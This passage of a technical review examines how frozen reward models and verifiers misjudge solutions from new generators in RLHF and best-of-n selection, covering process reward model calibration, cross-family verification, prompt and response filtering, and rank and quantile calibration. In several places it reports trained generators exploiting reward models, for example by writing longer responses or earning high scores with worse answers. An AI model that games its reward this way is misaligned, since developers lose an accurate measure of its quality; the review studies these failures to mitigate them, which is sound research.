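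On four test sets, with the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 as the generator, BayesianPRM lowered the average calibration error from 25.7% to 18.6%. It improved answer selection less. A single sample was correct 51.8% of the time. Taking the most common answer among 16 samples raised accuracy to 54.3%, selecting with an ordinary process reward model raised it to 55.0%, and selecting with BayesianPRM raised it to 56.5%. Leaving out the second stage lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points on average, similar to the variation between training runs.

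The second stage addresses mismatch only indirectly. It can't lower the score below the lowest estimate, and it does nothing when the layers agree. If every layer has learned A's success rate perfectly, they all output 0.8 for the prefix with the integral, and the corrected score is still 0.8 even though B succeeds 30% of the time. Qiao and colleagues keep the layers different by attaching a fixed random network to each, but the resulting disagreement need not reflect the gap between A and B. The correction can also only lower the score, so it would add to the error if the deployed generator were stronger than the one that supplied the labels. Methods that recalibrate step scores on a separate calibration set can address the gap more directly.

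### Labels from a weaker generator

Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite mismatch, with labels from a weaker generator. They trained a process reward model on labels from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct and used it to select solutions by OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B. With one attempt per problem, OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B solved 66.2% of a 500-problem MATH test set. Best-of-4 selection raised this to 69.1% and best-of-16 to 70.5%, but best-of-64 reached only 70.4%. With soft labels, accuracy peaked at 69.3% and fell to 68.3% at 64 samples.

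The old labels were therefore still useful for a stronger generator, but only to a limited extent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives low scores to steps from which the weaker generator couldn't reach the answer, even when the stronger one could. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also saw small gains beyond four samples, and signs of overoptimisation, when they used the DeepSeek-labelled reward model on DeepSeek's own solutions to the same problems, so a mismatch between generators can't be the only cause. A cleaner test would have both generators label the same prefixes, train one reward model on each set of labels, and compare their selections.

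### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

Even when a reward model judges only whether a finished solution is correct, its accuracy can depend on the generator, because generators make different kinds of mistake. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as both generators and verifiers, in all 225 pairings. The verifiers were general models with no special training as reward models. Each read a problem and a solution, wrote out a check, and then accepted or rejected the solution. The test covered 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on knowledge and verbal reasoning, all with known answers.

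The generator's strength had a large effect on how often verifiers rejected wrong solutions, but little effect on how often they accepted correct ones, which was above 70% for most pairings. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong solution. They found that weaker generators more often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong generators tend to carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution.

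Verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions to hard problems, partly because they tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one given. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake.

On problems of medium difficulty, a verifier's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve them, but on hard mathematics problems accuracy levelled off at about 65%. With strong generators, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B brought similarly small gains as verifiers, at most 10 points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so much stronger verifiers might do better.

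A fixed verifier can therefore help a weaker generator more than a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the accuracy gap between the accepted solutions was 2.5 points. Across whole subject areas, filtering typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong generator. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the best way to use computation at generation time varied with the generator and the difficulty of the problem.

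### Self-checking and checking across families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied how closely the verifier and generator are related. They used 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of tasks, and compared three arrangements: a model checking its own solutions, a model checking others from its family, and a model checking solutions from another family. They measured what they call verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the generator's accuracy without a verifier. If the generator is right with probability a, and the verifier accepts a share t of correct solutions and a share f of wrong ones, then

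gain = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f) − a.

The share of wrong solutions a verifier accepts can determine whether verification is worthwhile. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions. If the verifier rejects 68% of the wrong ones, as Qwen2.5-72B did for Llama-3.1-8B's, accuracy rises by 21 points. If it rejects only 17%, as it did for Qwen3-32B's, accuracy rises by 2 points. These gains come from a formula that assumes the generator keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a solution. Lu and colleagues found that the formula predicted real gains well with a limit of ten attempts and less well with a limit of three.

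For recent reasoning models, the gain from checking solutions was largest when the verifier came from a different family than the generator, smaller when both came from the same family, and minimal when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their family, and slightly fewer from other families. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks strengthened this pattern. It raised the problem-solving accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4 points on average but reduced their gain from checking their own work.

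One reason may be that these models already check their work as they write, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by DeepSeek's distilled models, but in only 1% to 2% of solutions by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Shared habits may be another reason. Among 108 pairings across families, when the two models' solutions were more alike, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions and the gain was smaller. Within families the evidence is weaker. When Lu and colleagues measured similarity by how predictable the verifier found the solutions, acceptance of wrong solutions still rose with similarity, but the gain also rose slightly.

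This seems to conflict with the finding by Malik and colleagues that reward models built on the generator's own base model worked better in PPO. But the settings differ, because Lu and colleagues trained neither the verifier nor the generator and only filtered finished solutions. Developers of process reward models also choose separately which generator completes the prefixes and which base model to train on the results. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained Llama 3.1 on labels from a Mistral generator and used it to select that generator's solutions. This avoids the label mismatch and may also avoid some shared mistakes, but they did not compare it with a reward model built on Mistral.

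### Training against a fixed verifier

A verifier may catch a smaller share of a generator's wrong solutions after training than before, because training favours the mistakes that the verifier accepts. Suppose half of a generator's wrong solutions contain careless errors, of which the verifier rejects 90%, and half contain subtle ones, of which it rejects 20%, so that it rejects 55% overall. If the developer fine-tunes the generator until its solutions match the mix that the verifier accepted, 89% of the remaining wrong solutions contain subtle errors. The verifier now rejects only 28% of the wrong solutions, although its weights have not changed and the generator may have become more accurate.

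Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two generators on the solutions that their process reward models ranked highest out of 16. Accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 32.5% for one generator and from 42.8% to 44.7% for the other. These figures don't measure how well the reward models would judge solutions from the fine-tuned generators. Measuring that would require new correctness labels for those solutions.

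Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that training with correctness labels can outperform imitating expert solutions, by a margin that grows with the square root of the number of tokens allowed. Their analysis uses labels for solutions sampled from the same base model that the developer then trains. A frozen verifier trained on another generator's solutions has no such labels for the new generator, so the result may not apply to it.

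### Longer solutions and recovered mistakes

A new generator may also write longer solutions than those in the reward model's training data, which is a particular problem for step-by-step scoring. Suppose a process reward model has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, independently, and rejects any solution with a flagged step. It would accept 90% of correct 5-step solutions but only 36% of correct 50-step solutions.

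Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared outcome and process reward models under the same training protocol, building each in a generative version and a discriminative version that outputs a score directly. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a process reward model's squared error in the logarithm of the score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome reward model's stays below a fixed limit.

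Their measurements support this more strongly for generative process reward models than for discriminative ones. Across subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the improvement over majority voting (picking the most common answer) was −0.61 for the generative process reward model, −0.06 for the discriminative one, and 0.40 and 0.32 for the two kinds of outcome reward model. But when they grouped individual solutions by length, both kinds of process reward model got worse on longer solutions relative to the outcome models.

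Process reward models also have trouble with solutions that recover from an error. They are usually trained on the assumption that every step after the first mistake is also wrong. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but still reach the correct answer. Process reward models did particularly badly on these, and the 7-billion-parameter versions did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones. Outcome reward models improved with size. To check that the outcome models had not memorised the answers, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, and the models' performance dropped sharply.

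Recovery also makes the labels depend on the labelling generator again. A generator that never rechecks its work might reach the correct answer from a prefix containing an arithmetic error 5% of the time, while one that often rechecks might do so 60% of the time. Labels from the first would teach a reward model to reject a prefix from which the second usually succeeds. Lu and colleagues found that model families differ in self-checking, which suggests that such cases could be common, although their count of phrases doesn't show how often the checks corrected anything.

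### Domains beyond mathematics

Most process reward models learn from mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a generative model trained on mathematics could generalize to other subjects. The model, ThinkPRM, writes a long check of every step before giving its verdicts. It was fine-tuned on 1,000 such checks, covering about 8,000 step labels, and compared with a discriminative model trained on about 712,000 labels from the same mathematics dataset. In best-of-n selection, ThinkPRM scored 8 points higher than the discriminative model on physics questions and 4.5 points higher on programming problems.

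The test sets had only 86 physics questions and 200 programming problems, so these leads amount to about seven extra correct answers in physics and nine in programming. A second discriminative model, trained on many mathematics labels from other sources, also did poorly on programming, so the pattern is less likely to be due to chance.

In tests by Lee and colleagues on mathematics alone, the two generative reward models beat the two discriminative ones, as in the work of Khalifa and colleagues. The ranking changed when Lee and colleagues trained all four kinds of model on 14 subjects, from law to physics, and tested each one on solutions from five generators. The generative outcome reward model did best overall, the two discriminative models were about level, and the generative process reward model did worst.

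The labels may explain part of the difference. People had labelled the steps in the mathematics data, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled those for the 14 subjects. Lee and colleagues kept a written check for training only if all its step verdicts matched these labels, and checks of long solutions often didn't. The generative process reward model therefore trained on unusually short solutions, and it did worse in subjects where its training and test lengths differed more. Relaxing the filter and improving the labels did not help, but these changes barely reduced the difference in length, so they are a weak test of whether that difference hurt the model.

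The two studies agree more closely on subjects with little training data. On separate sets of medical and legal questions, both generative models clearly beat both discriminative ones. When Lee and colleagues trained on a single subject instead of all 14, the discriminative models lost a lot of accuracy and the generative ones lost little. The advantage in transfer therefore seems to come from writing out a check, which draws on what the language model already knows, rather than from scoring each step. Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with discriminative models, prompted judges and majority voting, so they didn't test whether a generative outcome reward model would transfer just as well.

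Generative reward models take longer to run than discriminative ones because they write out their checks. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, which averaged ten checks per solution, the generative outcome reward model took 0.057 seconds per solution and the generative process reward model took 0.031 seconds, compared with 0.0005 seconds for either discriminative model. The process version was faster than the outcome version because it stops at the first step it judges wrong, so it can also miss cases where the solution later recovers.

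## Choosing prompts and a starting generator that suit the reward model

A developer can avoid some mismatches between a frozen reward model and a new generator before reinforcement learning begins, because the training prompts and the generator's initial state both affect which texts the reward model will score.

### Training on the reward model's own prompts

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained reasoning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters in reinforcement learning stages, each for a different domain. The first stage was RLHF with a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. Prompts outside the reward model's training distribution often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, which the researchers attribute to inaccurate scores. They therefore used only a subset of the prompts from the reward model's preference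 pairs.

They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, because later stages could train on these subjects with answer checkers and test programs, which are more reliable than a reward model. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts lowered performance on the AIME 2025 competition problems by 2%. Without them, RLHF raised the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 71.6% to 75.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to shorter, less repetitive responses, which leave more room for useful reasoning within the length limit.

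But the same model's score on IFEval, which tests strict instructions such as word limits, fell from 66.3% to 45.5%. Although the RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with qualities that people like, even where these conflicted with the literal instruction. This is a task shift, so familiar prompts could not prevent it. A later stage with rule-based checks raised the score above its level before RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) moved that stage ahead of RLHF and reports that RLHF with a generative reward model then had a negligible effect on instruction following, though other parts of the training had changed too.

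The coverage bound doesn't capture the benefit of restricting prompts. If a developer trains on half of the labelled prompts, each remaining prompt becomes twice as common, so C_prompt rises from 1 to √(0.5 × 2²), or about 1.41. The bound gets worse because the reward model's errors could all lie in the half that the developer kept. The restriction helps only if the dropped prompts have the larger errors.

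Wang and colleagues also limited response shift by normally giving the reward model only the final answer, without the generator's long reasoning. When a generator ran out of space while still reasoning, the reward model received the unfinished text and typically gave it a low score. This happened to discourage rambling, but a reward model not trained on such text could also have overrated it.

A larger reward model may tolerate unfamiliar responses better. The researchers trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter generator. Training with the largest reward model gave the best chat quality after a correction for style, and about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than training with the smallest. With the smallest, the generator tended to earn higher scores by writing longer responses, and training stayed stable for only 350 steps,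 or 950 with extra measures such as bounded rewards. The 72-billion-parameter model needed no such measures. The evidence on stability is weaker than the evidence on chat quality and accuracy, because the 72-billion-parameter runs with and without these measures used a different generator.

### Finding prompts on which the two models clash

A developer may need prompts that the reward model's training data don't include. *It Takes Two* (2024) proposes a score called SEAM for finding the prompts on which a particular reward model is likely to misjudge a particular generator's responses. Lu, Shen and colleagues used questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and built ten generators and ten reward models from LLaMa2-7B by varying the amount of training data. When they ran reinforcement learning with each pairing, better starting models led to better policies only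 up to a point.

To find out why, they had two of the generators answer 1,000 questions. Annotators with expertise in computer science chose the better answer in each pair without knowing which model had written it, and the researchers compared these choices with those of their best reward model. The choices differed on 35% of pairs according to the abstract, but on about 40% according to the account of the experiment. The higher figure fits the appendix, which reports 60.5% agreement. Agreement was no better with models of 13 or 70 billion parameters.

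The generators may explain less of the mismatch than the paper suggests. The appendix lists the 7-billion-parameter generator's performance as 66.1 and the reward model's as 5.24. The researchers rate generators on a ten-point scale and reward models by percentage accuracy, so the column headings are probably swapped. If so, the reward model was about 66% accurate on ordinary preference pairs, only 6 percentage points better than on the generators' answers. Still, removing the questions that showed a mismatch significantly improved the trained policy.

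SEAM replaces the annotators with an automatic estimate. For a prompt x with a good reference answer y_good, it takes a sample of answers y′ that are known to be worse and adds up

P(y′|x) × max(r(x, y′) − r(x, y_good), 0),

where P is the generator's probability of writing y′ before reinforcement learning. Each term multiplies the probability of a misjudged response by the size of the misjudgement. Suppose the reference answer scores 1.0. A worse answer that scores 1.6, and that the generator writes 2% of the time, adds 0.012. One that scores 0.7 adds nothing, because the reward model ranks it correctly. A strange string that scores 5.0 adds almost nothing if the generator would write it once in a billion attempts.

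Lu and colleagues tried three ways of producing the worse answers, with 30 per question:

- SEAM-Contrast takes good answers to similar but different questions.
- SEAM-GPT has GPT-4 write answers with mistakes or irrelevant material.
- SEAM-Adv alters text until the reward model prefers it to the reference answer.

SEAM as defined above is never negative, and a high value marks a bad prompt. But the probability of a whole response shrinks with its length, so the researchers replace P with log P divided by the length. This makes the score negative, and they discard the prompts with the lowest values. A larger misjudgement still makes a prompt more likely to be discarded, as it should, but the new formula reverses the effect of probability. With a misjudgement of 0.6, a plausible response with an average log-probability of −1.8 per token contributes −1.08, while an implausible one at −9.5 contributes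 −5.7 and so counts more against the prompt. Taking the exponential of the average log-probability would restore the intended order. If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, their results support removing prompts with large misjudgements, but not the weighting by probability.

According to the abstract, filtering out 20% of the prompts before training improved the policy's performance by 4.5%. Removing 20% at random made no significant difference. SEAM-GPT worked best and SEAM-Adv worst, probably because the generator would rarely write the adversarial answers. GPT-4 also graded the final policies, which may have favoured SEAM-GPT because it relied on GPT-4 to determine what a bad answer looks like.

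The abstract also reports a 4% gain over standard augmentation, but in that experiment Lu and colleagues created extra training examples from the worst prompts and retrained both the generator and the reward model on them. The figure therefore doesn't apply to a frozen reward model.

A prompt filter computed for one generator may be partly reusable for another. Across three pairings of weaker and stronger models, the worst 20% of prompts overlapped by 64% to 72%, compared with 20% by chance. But all these models came from LLaMa2-7B, and a generator from another family might share fewer of the bad prompts.

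### High scores as a warning sign

SEAM needs a reference answer and worse answers for every prompt. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use only the scores from an initial training run to choose prompts. The researchers, at ByteDance, added five million new prompts to an original one million, but RLHF did not produce a better model. Their generative reward model compared each response with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant equal quality. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but manual inspection showed that many of these responses were worse than the reference and exploited the reward model, a problem that grew with the score.

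The Pre-PPO method keeps the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. With a generator of about 150 billion parameters, adding these prompts to the original ones raised the average test score from 34.0 to 35.1. With a smaller generator, keeping 10% worked better than keeping 20% or 50%. These comparisons don't separate the effect of choosing low-scoring prompts from the effect of adding fewer prompts. Separating them would require a run with a random 10% of the new prompts.

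Low scores can also mean that a prompt is too hard. If every response fails, the scores hardly differ and the generator learns little, as the work on reward variance implies. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers trained an open model. They dropped prompts that the generator already solved and, in most stages, those that it never solved.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a warm start

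Supervised fine-tuning trains a generator to imitate example responses. If the examples resemble the responses in the reward model's training data, the generator's outputs will also resemble them at the start of reinforcement learning.

Suppose 90% of the reward model's training responses are plain prose and 10% are bulleted lists, while a new generator writes lists 80% of the time. C_gen, the response factor in the coverage bound, is then about 2.5. Fine-tuning the generator to write lists only 20% of the time lowers C_gen to about 1.05. This benefit can shrink when the generator is then trained against the reward model. If the reward model overrates lists so much that the optimal policy multiplies their odds by seven, lists will make up 97% of the output without fine-tuning and 64% with it. The starting point still affects the result because the KL penalty is measured from the fine-tuned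 model.

InstructGPT made this sequence standard in 2022, with fine-tuning on human demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Meta followed it for the Llama 2 chat models in 2023, but also collected new comparisons and updated its reward models as the generator improved. The usual procedure matches the generator and reward model with almost no extra work. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that developers typically build the reward model from the fine-tuned generator. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues also used that generator's responses as the reward model's training pairs for programming. A developer who pairs a new generator with an old reward model has to recreate this match.

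The evidence that fine-tuning can make a generator better suited to a reward model is indirect. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned generators on between zero and 10,000 examples, and more examples generally led to better policies until the gains levelled off. But fine-tuning also improved the quality of the answers, so the gains may not have come from any closer resemblance to the reward model's data. A direct test would fine-tune separate copies of one generator on two equally good sets of examples, only one of which resembles that data.

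Fine-tuning can also weaken the match between the generator and the reward model. Imitating an older model's responses may hold back a stronger generator, and developers now use fine-tuning mainly to build skills. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned on nine million examples from 17 public datasets, with responses from many models, to give the generator broad abilities and consistent formats. They then placed RLHF last, after six other reinforcement learning stages, because its preference-based reward is the easiest to exploit and running it late gives the generator less time to do so. NVIDIA's first Nemotron-Cascade put RLHF before the other stages. When RLHF comes last, the earlier stages may already have moved the generator's responses away from the reward model's training data.

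### Filtering responses instead of prompts

Policy filtration keeps every prompt but trains on only some of the responses. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 164 programming problems, grouped them by reward-model score and calculated the share of correct programs in each group. When they repeated this ten times, the share was consistent in groups with high or low scores but varied in those with moderate scores.

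The PF-PPO method has the generator write several responses to each prompt and ranks them by the reward model's score. The "best-random" filter selects the top response half the time and otherwise a random one of the others. The "best-worst" filter selects the top or bottom response with equal probability. A third filter always selects the top response.

| Training method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
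|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 74.2% | 70.8% | 15.2% |
| PPO on all sampled responses | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |
| PF-PPO, top response only | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |

Training only on top responses did badly, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of bad examples to learn from. The abstract's gains of 7.9%, 0.7% and 10.0% appear to be relative improvements over other methods. The best-random filter beats PPO trained on all the responses by 0.9 to 3.2 points, and 3.2 points on the LeetCode test is five problems.

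Avoiding unreliable scores probably explains only part of the gain. On two sets of school math problems, PPO with the best-random filter scored 2.1 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary PPO when both used a Bradley-Terry reward model. It also scored 1.7 and 0.4 points higher when the reward came from an answer checker, which has no unreliable middle range. In a broader test of eight kinds of task, filtering raised scores on six by 1.0 to 2.3 points and left programming and science about the same.

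Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing a filter before training by calculating R², the share of the variation in correctness that the scores explain. This requires correctness labels for some of the fine-tuned generator's responses. On groups of responses with similar scores, R² was 0.886 without a filter, 0.952 with best-worst and 0.454 with top responses only. R² is only a rough guide, however. Removing the middle of a range tends to raise it even if the errors stay the same size. The paper also gives two values for best-random, 0.922 and 0.841, and the second is below the unfiltered figure even though best-random did better in training.

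The finding that high scores are reliable seems to contradict Shen and colleagues, who found the worst exploitation among high-scoring responses. The results may differ because the reward models for programming had trained on the same generator's responses to similar prompts. With a new generator or new prompts, a developer should label some top-scoring responses before adopting a filter that favours them.

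### The cost of leaving prompts out

Excluded prompts give the generator no training signal from the reward model. Mathematics and programming have other sources of reward, but a developer who excludes requests for legal advice or poetry may have nothing to use instead. The excluded prompts may also be the ones that matter most, if the developer chose the new generator for work that the old annotators never saw. When Lu and colleagues varied the share of prompts they removed, performance rose until they had removed about 40% and then declined.

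The generator's behaviour on prompts excluded from training can still change, because training on the remaining prompts changes the same weights. NVIDIA's models improved at mathematics without any mathematics prompts in RLHF, but they could as easily have got worse. A developer who excludes prompts from training still needs to test the generator on them.

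## Rescaling a frozen reward model's scores for a particular generator

A developer can convert a frozen reward model's scores into a quantity with a fixed meaning for the generator in use, such as a percentile or a probability of success. The conversion requires samples from that generator, and sometimes correctness labels, but the original scores remain available. Unlike leaving out prompts, it doesn't change which texts the reward model has to score.

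### Percentiles among the reference model's responses

Let C(x, y) be the rank-calibrated score that Balashankar and colleagues use: the share of the reference model's responses to prompt x that score below y, plus half the share that tie with it. (This C is unrelated to the constant in the coverage bound.) If no two responses tie, then C is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for responses drawn from the reference model, whatever the prompt and however the raw scores are distributed. To see why, let s be the score that a share u of the reference responses do not exceed. A response has C ≤ u exactly when its score is at most s, which happens with probability u, as the definition of a uniform distribution requires. Real responses sometimes tie, so in practice C is only roughly uniform.

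Suppose the reference model has five equally likely responses to each of two prompts, one asking for a poem and the other asking how a bill becomes law.

| Response | Poem, raw score | Bill, raw score | Calibrated reward, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −2.0 | 1.10 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.3 |
| Third | 1.0 | 1.15 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 1.16 | 0.7 |
| Highest | 6.0 | 1.20 | 0.9 |

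With raw scores and β = 1, the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective raises the top poem's share from 20% to 94%, but the top explanation's share only to 21%. No single β suits both prompts for the raw scores. With calibrated rewards and β = 0.2, both shares rise to 64%.

Real reward models have this problem. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 reference responses to each of ten prompts and compared the scores with their ranks. The relation was far from linear for most prompts, and its shape varied between prompts.

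The average of C over a policy's responses is the policy's win rate, the chance that one of its responses outscores one from the reference model. Training on C with a KL penalty therefore maximises the win rate for a given KL divergence. Since C is uniform under the reference model, the optimal policy's percentiles have a density proportional to e^(u/β) on every prompt. At β = 0.1 this gives a win rate of 90% and a KL of about 1.3, regardless of the reward model or generator. The reward variance at the start of training is also 1/12 for every prompt, so no prompt is slow to train merely because its raw scores lie close together.

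The drawback is that scores are sometimes close because the responses are about equally good. A gap of 0.1 between the best and worst explanations means that the reward model gives only a 52% probability that a person would prefer the best one. A gap of 8 between the poems corresponds to more than 99.9%. Rank calibration treats the two gaps as equal, so it pushes the generator as hard towards a barely preferred explanation as towards a clearly preferred poem.

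The percentiles also have to be estimated from a finite sample. With K reference responses to a prompt, every estimated percentile is within √(log(2/δ)/(2K)) of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ, by a standard inequality. For the 100 responses per prompt that Balashankar and colleagues used, the bound is 0.14 at 95% confidence. Responses that outscore the whole sample also all get the same estimated percentile, and a trained policy may write many of them. At the optimum for β = 0.1, about 10% of the policy's responses lie above the reference model's 99th percentile.

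In the experiments, a small PaLM 2 model trained with PPO on calibrated rewards reached a better trade-off between win rate and KL than competing methods on two dialogue tasks, and about the same trade-off on summarisation. It performed about as well as a model trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each prompt during training and compares each score with the group's average. Rank calibration also needs extra sampling, but the developer can do it once before training and store the results.

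### Adjusting the percentiles for best-of-n

A developer who plans to use best-of-n after training needs a different policy from one who plans to use single responses. For example, policies P and Q both have a KL of about 0.7. P always writes responses from the top half of the reference model's range, spread evenly. Q writes responses from the top tenth 58% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine tenths. When each side gives a single response, P beats the reference model 75% of the time and Q beats it 74% of the time. When each side uses best-of-4, P wins 69% of the time and Q 86%, because best-of-4 discards most of Q's weak responses.

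The general formula takes two steps. Let F(u) be the share of the trained policy's responses at or below percentile u. The highest of its n responses falls below u with probability F(u)^n, and the reference model's best percentile has the density n·u^(n−1) given earlier, so

win rate = 1 − n ∫₀¹ F(u)^n u^(n−1) du.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that the policy with the best trade-off between this win rate and KL also solves the ordinary KL-regularised objective, with a transformed reward Φ(C) in place of C. For best-of-n,

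Φ(u) = −n² ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)^(n−1) v^(n−1) dv.

The policy determines F, and F determines the reward that produces the policy, so the method computes each from the other in turn until neither changes. Because percentiles have the same distribution on every prompt, this computation can be done once, on a toy model with no text.

In the toy model, the simpler function e^(10u) works almost as well for best-of-4. It gives the most weight to the top of the range, so rising from the 90th percentile to the top adds about 13,900 to the reward, compared with about 8,100 for rising from the bottom to the 90th percentile. For best-of-2, the gentler e^(5u) is better.

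Training with e^(10u) raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarisation, compared with the best competing method. The same approach works against an attacker who samples many responses and picks the most harmful. Against this attacker, the transformation has to emphasise the bottom of the range, and it improved the win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%.

A larger PaLM 2 reward model, rather than people, judged these comparisons. It agreed with human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs. It was trained on the same preference datasets as the reward model used to train the generator, so the two could share mistakes. If both overrate the same kind of response, a transformation that favours the highest scores would raise the measured win rate without improving the responses.

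### Probabilities of success for one generator

Percentiles can't tell a developer whether any response to a prompt is correct. For that, the score has to become a probability. The simplest tool is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers a and b to a set of labelled responses and replaces a raw probability p with

σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b).

The number a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them up or down. Fixing b at zero gives temperature scaling. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits any non-decreasing step function.

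Each of these methods uses only the score. If a reward model outputs 0.9 for both an easy problem that the generator solves 90% of the time and a hard one that it solves 10% of the time, the methods give both the same corrected value. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found that such methods often reduced error on familiar mathematics but usually failed on AIME, whose problems are much harder.

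The alternative method also uses the reward model's internal representation of the problem. For each of 500 MATH training problems, the generator in use wrote eight solutions, then eight completions from every step. Each step's label is the share of its completions that are correct. This gives labels specific to this generator, which avoids the label mismatch described earlier. With ten steps per solution, the method takes 320,000 completions for each new generator, and checking them requires an answer key.

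They then fitted quantiles of the success probability. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate that the true probability should fall below only one time in ten. For a quantile level τ, an estimate q and an observed success rate p, the loss is

τ · max(0, p − q) + (1 − τ) · max(0, q − p).

At τ = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. Raising q slightly increases the loss at a rate of 1 − τ when q is too high and decreases it at a rate of τ when q is too low. These effects balance when q is too high a fraction τ of the time, which makes q the τ quantile.

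The reward model in this method is frozen only in a loose sense. Park and colleagues keep its original weights but add a new output layer and a small set of trainable weights (a LoRA adapter). One pass gives both the old score and the new estimates.

In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) leave the whole reward model unchanged and train a separate network on its hidden states. They point out that quantile regression fits each level separately, so its estimates can contradict one another. For example, it might put the 10% quantile at 0.4 and the 20% quantile at 0.3, although a higher quantile can't have a lower value. Their method uses optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. On a line, the optimal plan never lets two points cross, so it sends each quantile of the first distribution to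 the same quantile of the second. They represent this map as the slope of a convex function, since such a slope never decreases, and let its shape depend on the hidden states. The developer can then read off any quantile without retraining.

Both groups tested the same 7-billion-parameter process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with the same six generators. The table gives calibration errors averaged over the generators.

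| Experiment | Scores | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Original | 0.168 | 0.377 |
| Park and colleagues | Quantile regression | 0.108 | 0.069 |
| Ma and colleagues | Original | 0.280 | 0.662 |
| Ma and colleagues | Quantile regression, their version | 0.160 | 0.484 |
| Ma and colleagues | Optimal transport | 0.093 | 0.325 |

The original scores were too high almost everywhere, and most of all on AIME. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Park and colleagues reduced the AIME error from 0.508 to 0.069.

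The two experiments don't establish which method is better. Their errors for the unchanged reward model differ greatly, so they can't have measured the same thing. Ma and colleagues also fitted their quantile regression as a single layer on frozen hidden states, without the adapter, so their result favours transport over a weaker version of the older method. Their MATH-500 figures include problems they used for training, which makes the AIME figures the fairer test.

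A low error on AIME can also be easy to achieve. The smallest generator, Llama-3.2-1B, solves only 0.4% of these problems, so a model that always predicts failure would be almost perfectly calibrated for it. Park and colleagues also report an error that weights each group of predictions equally, regardless of size. By that measure, the average AIME error fell from 0.41 to 0.23. The remaining error must lie mostly in the rarer predictions that give a higher chance of success.

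### How many samples a question needs

A calibrated probability lets a developer spend more samples on hard questions. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all N are wrong is (1 − p)^N. To have at least one correct sample with probability g, the developer needs

N ≥ log(1 − g) / log(1 − p).

If g = 0.99 and a generator solves a problem 30% of the time, it needs 13 samples. A reward model might instead estimate its success rate at 80%, because that was the rate for the generator that supplied the reward model's labels. The formula then gives 3 samples, and the chance that at least one is correct is only 66%.

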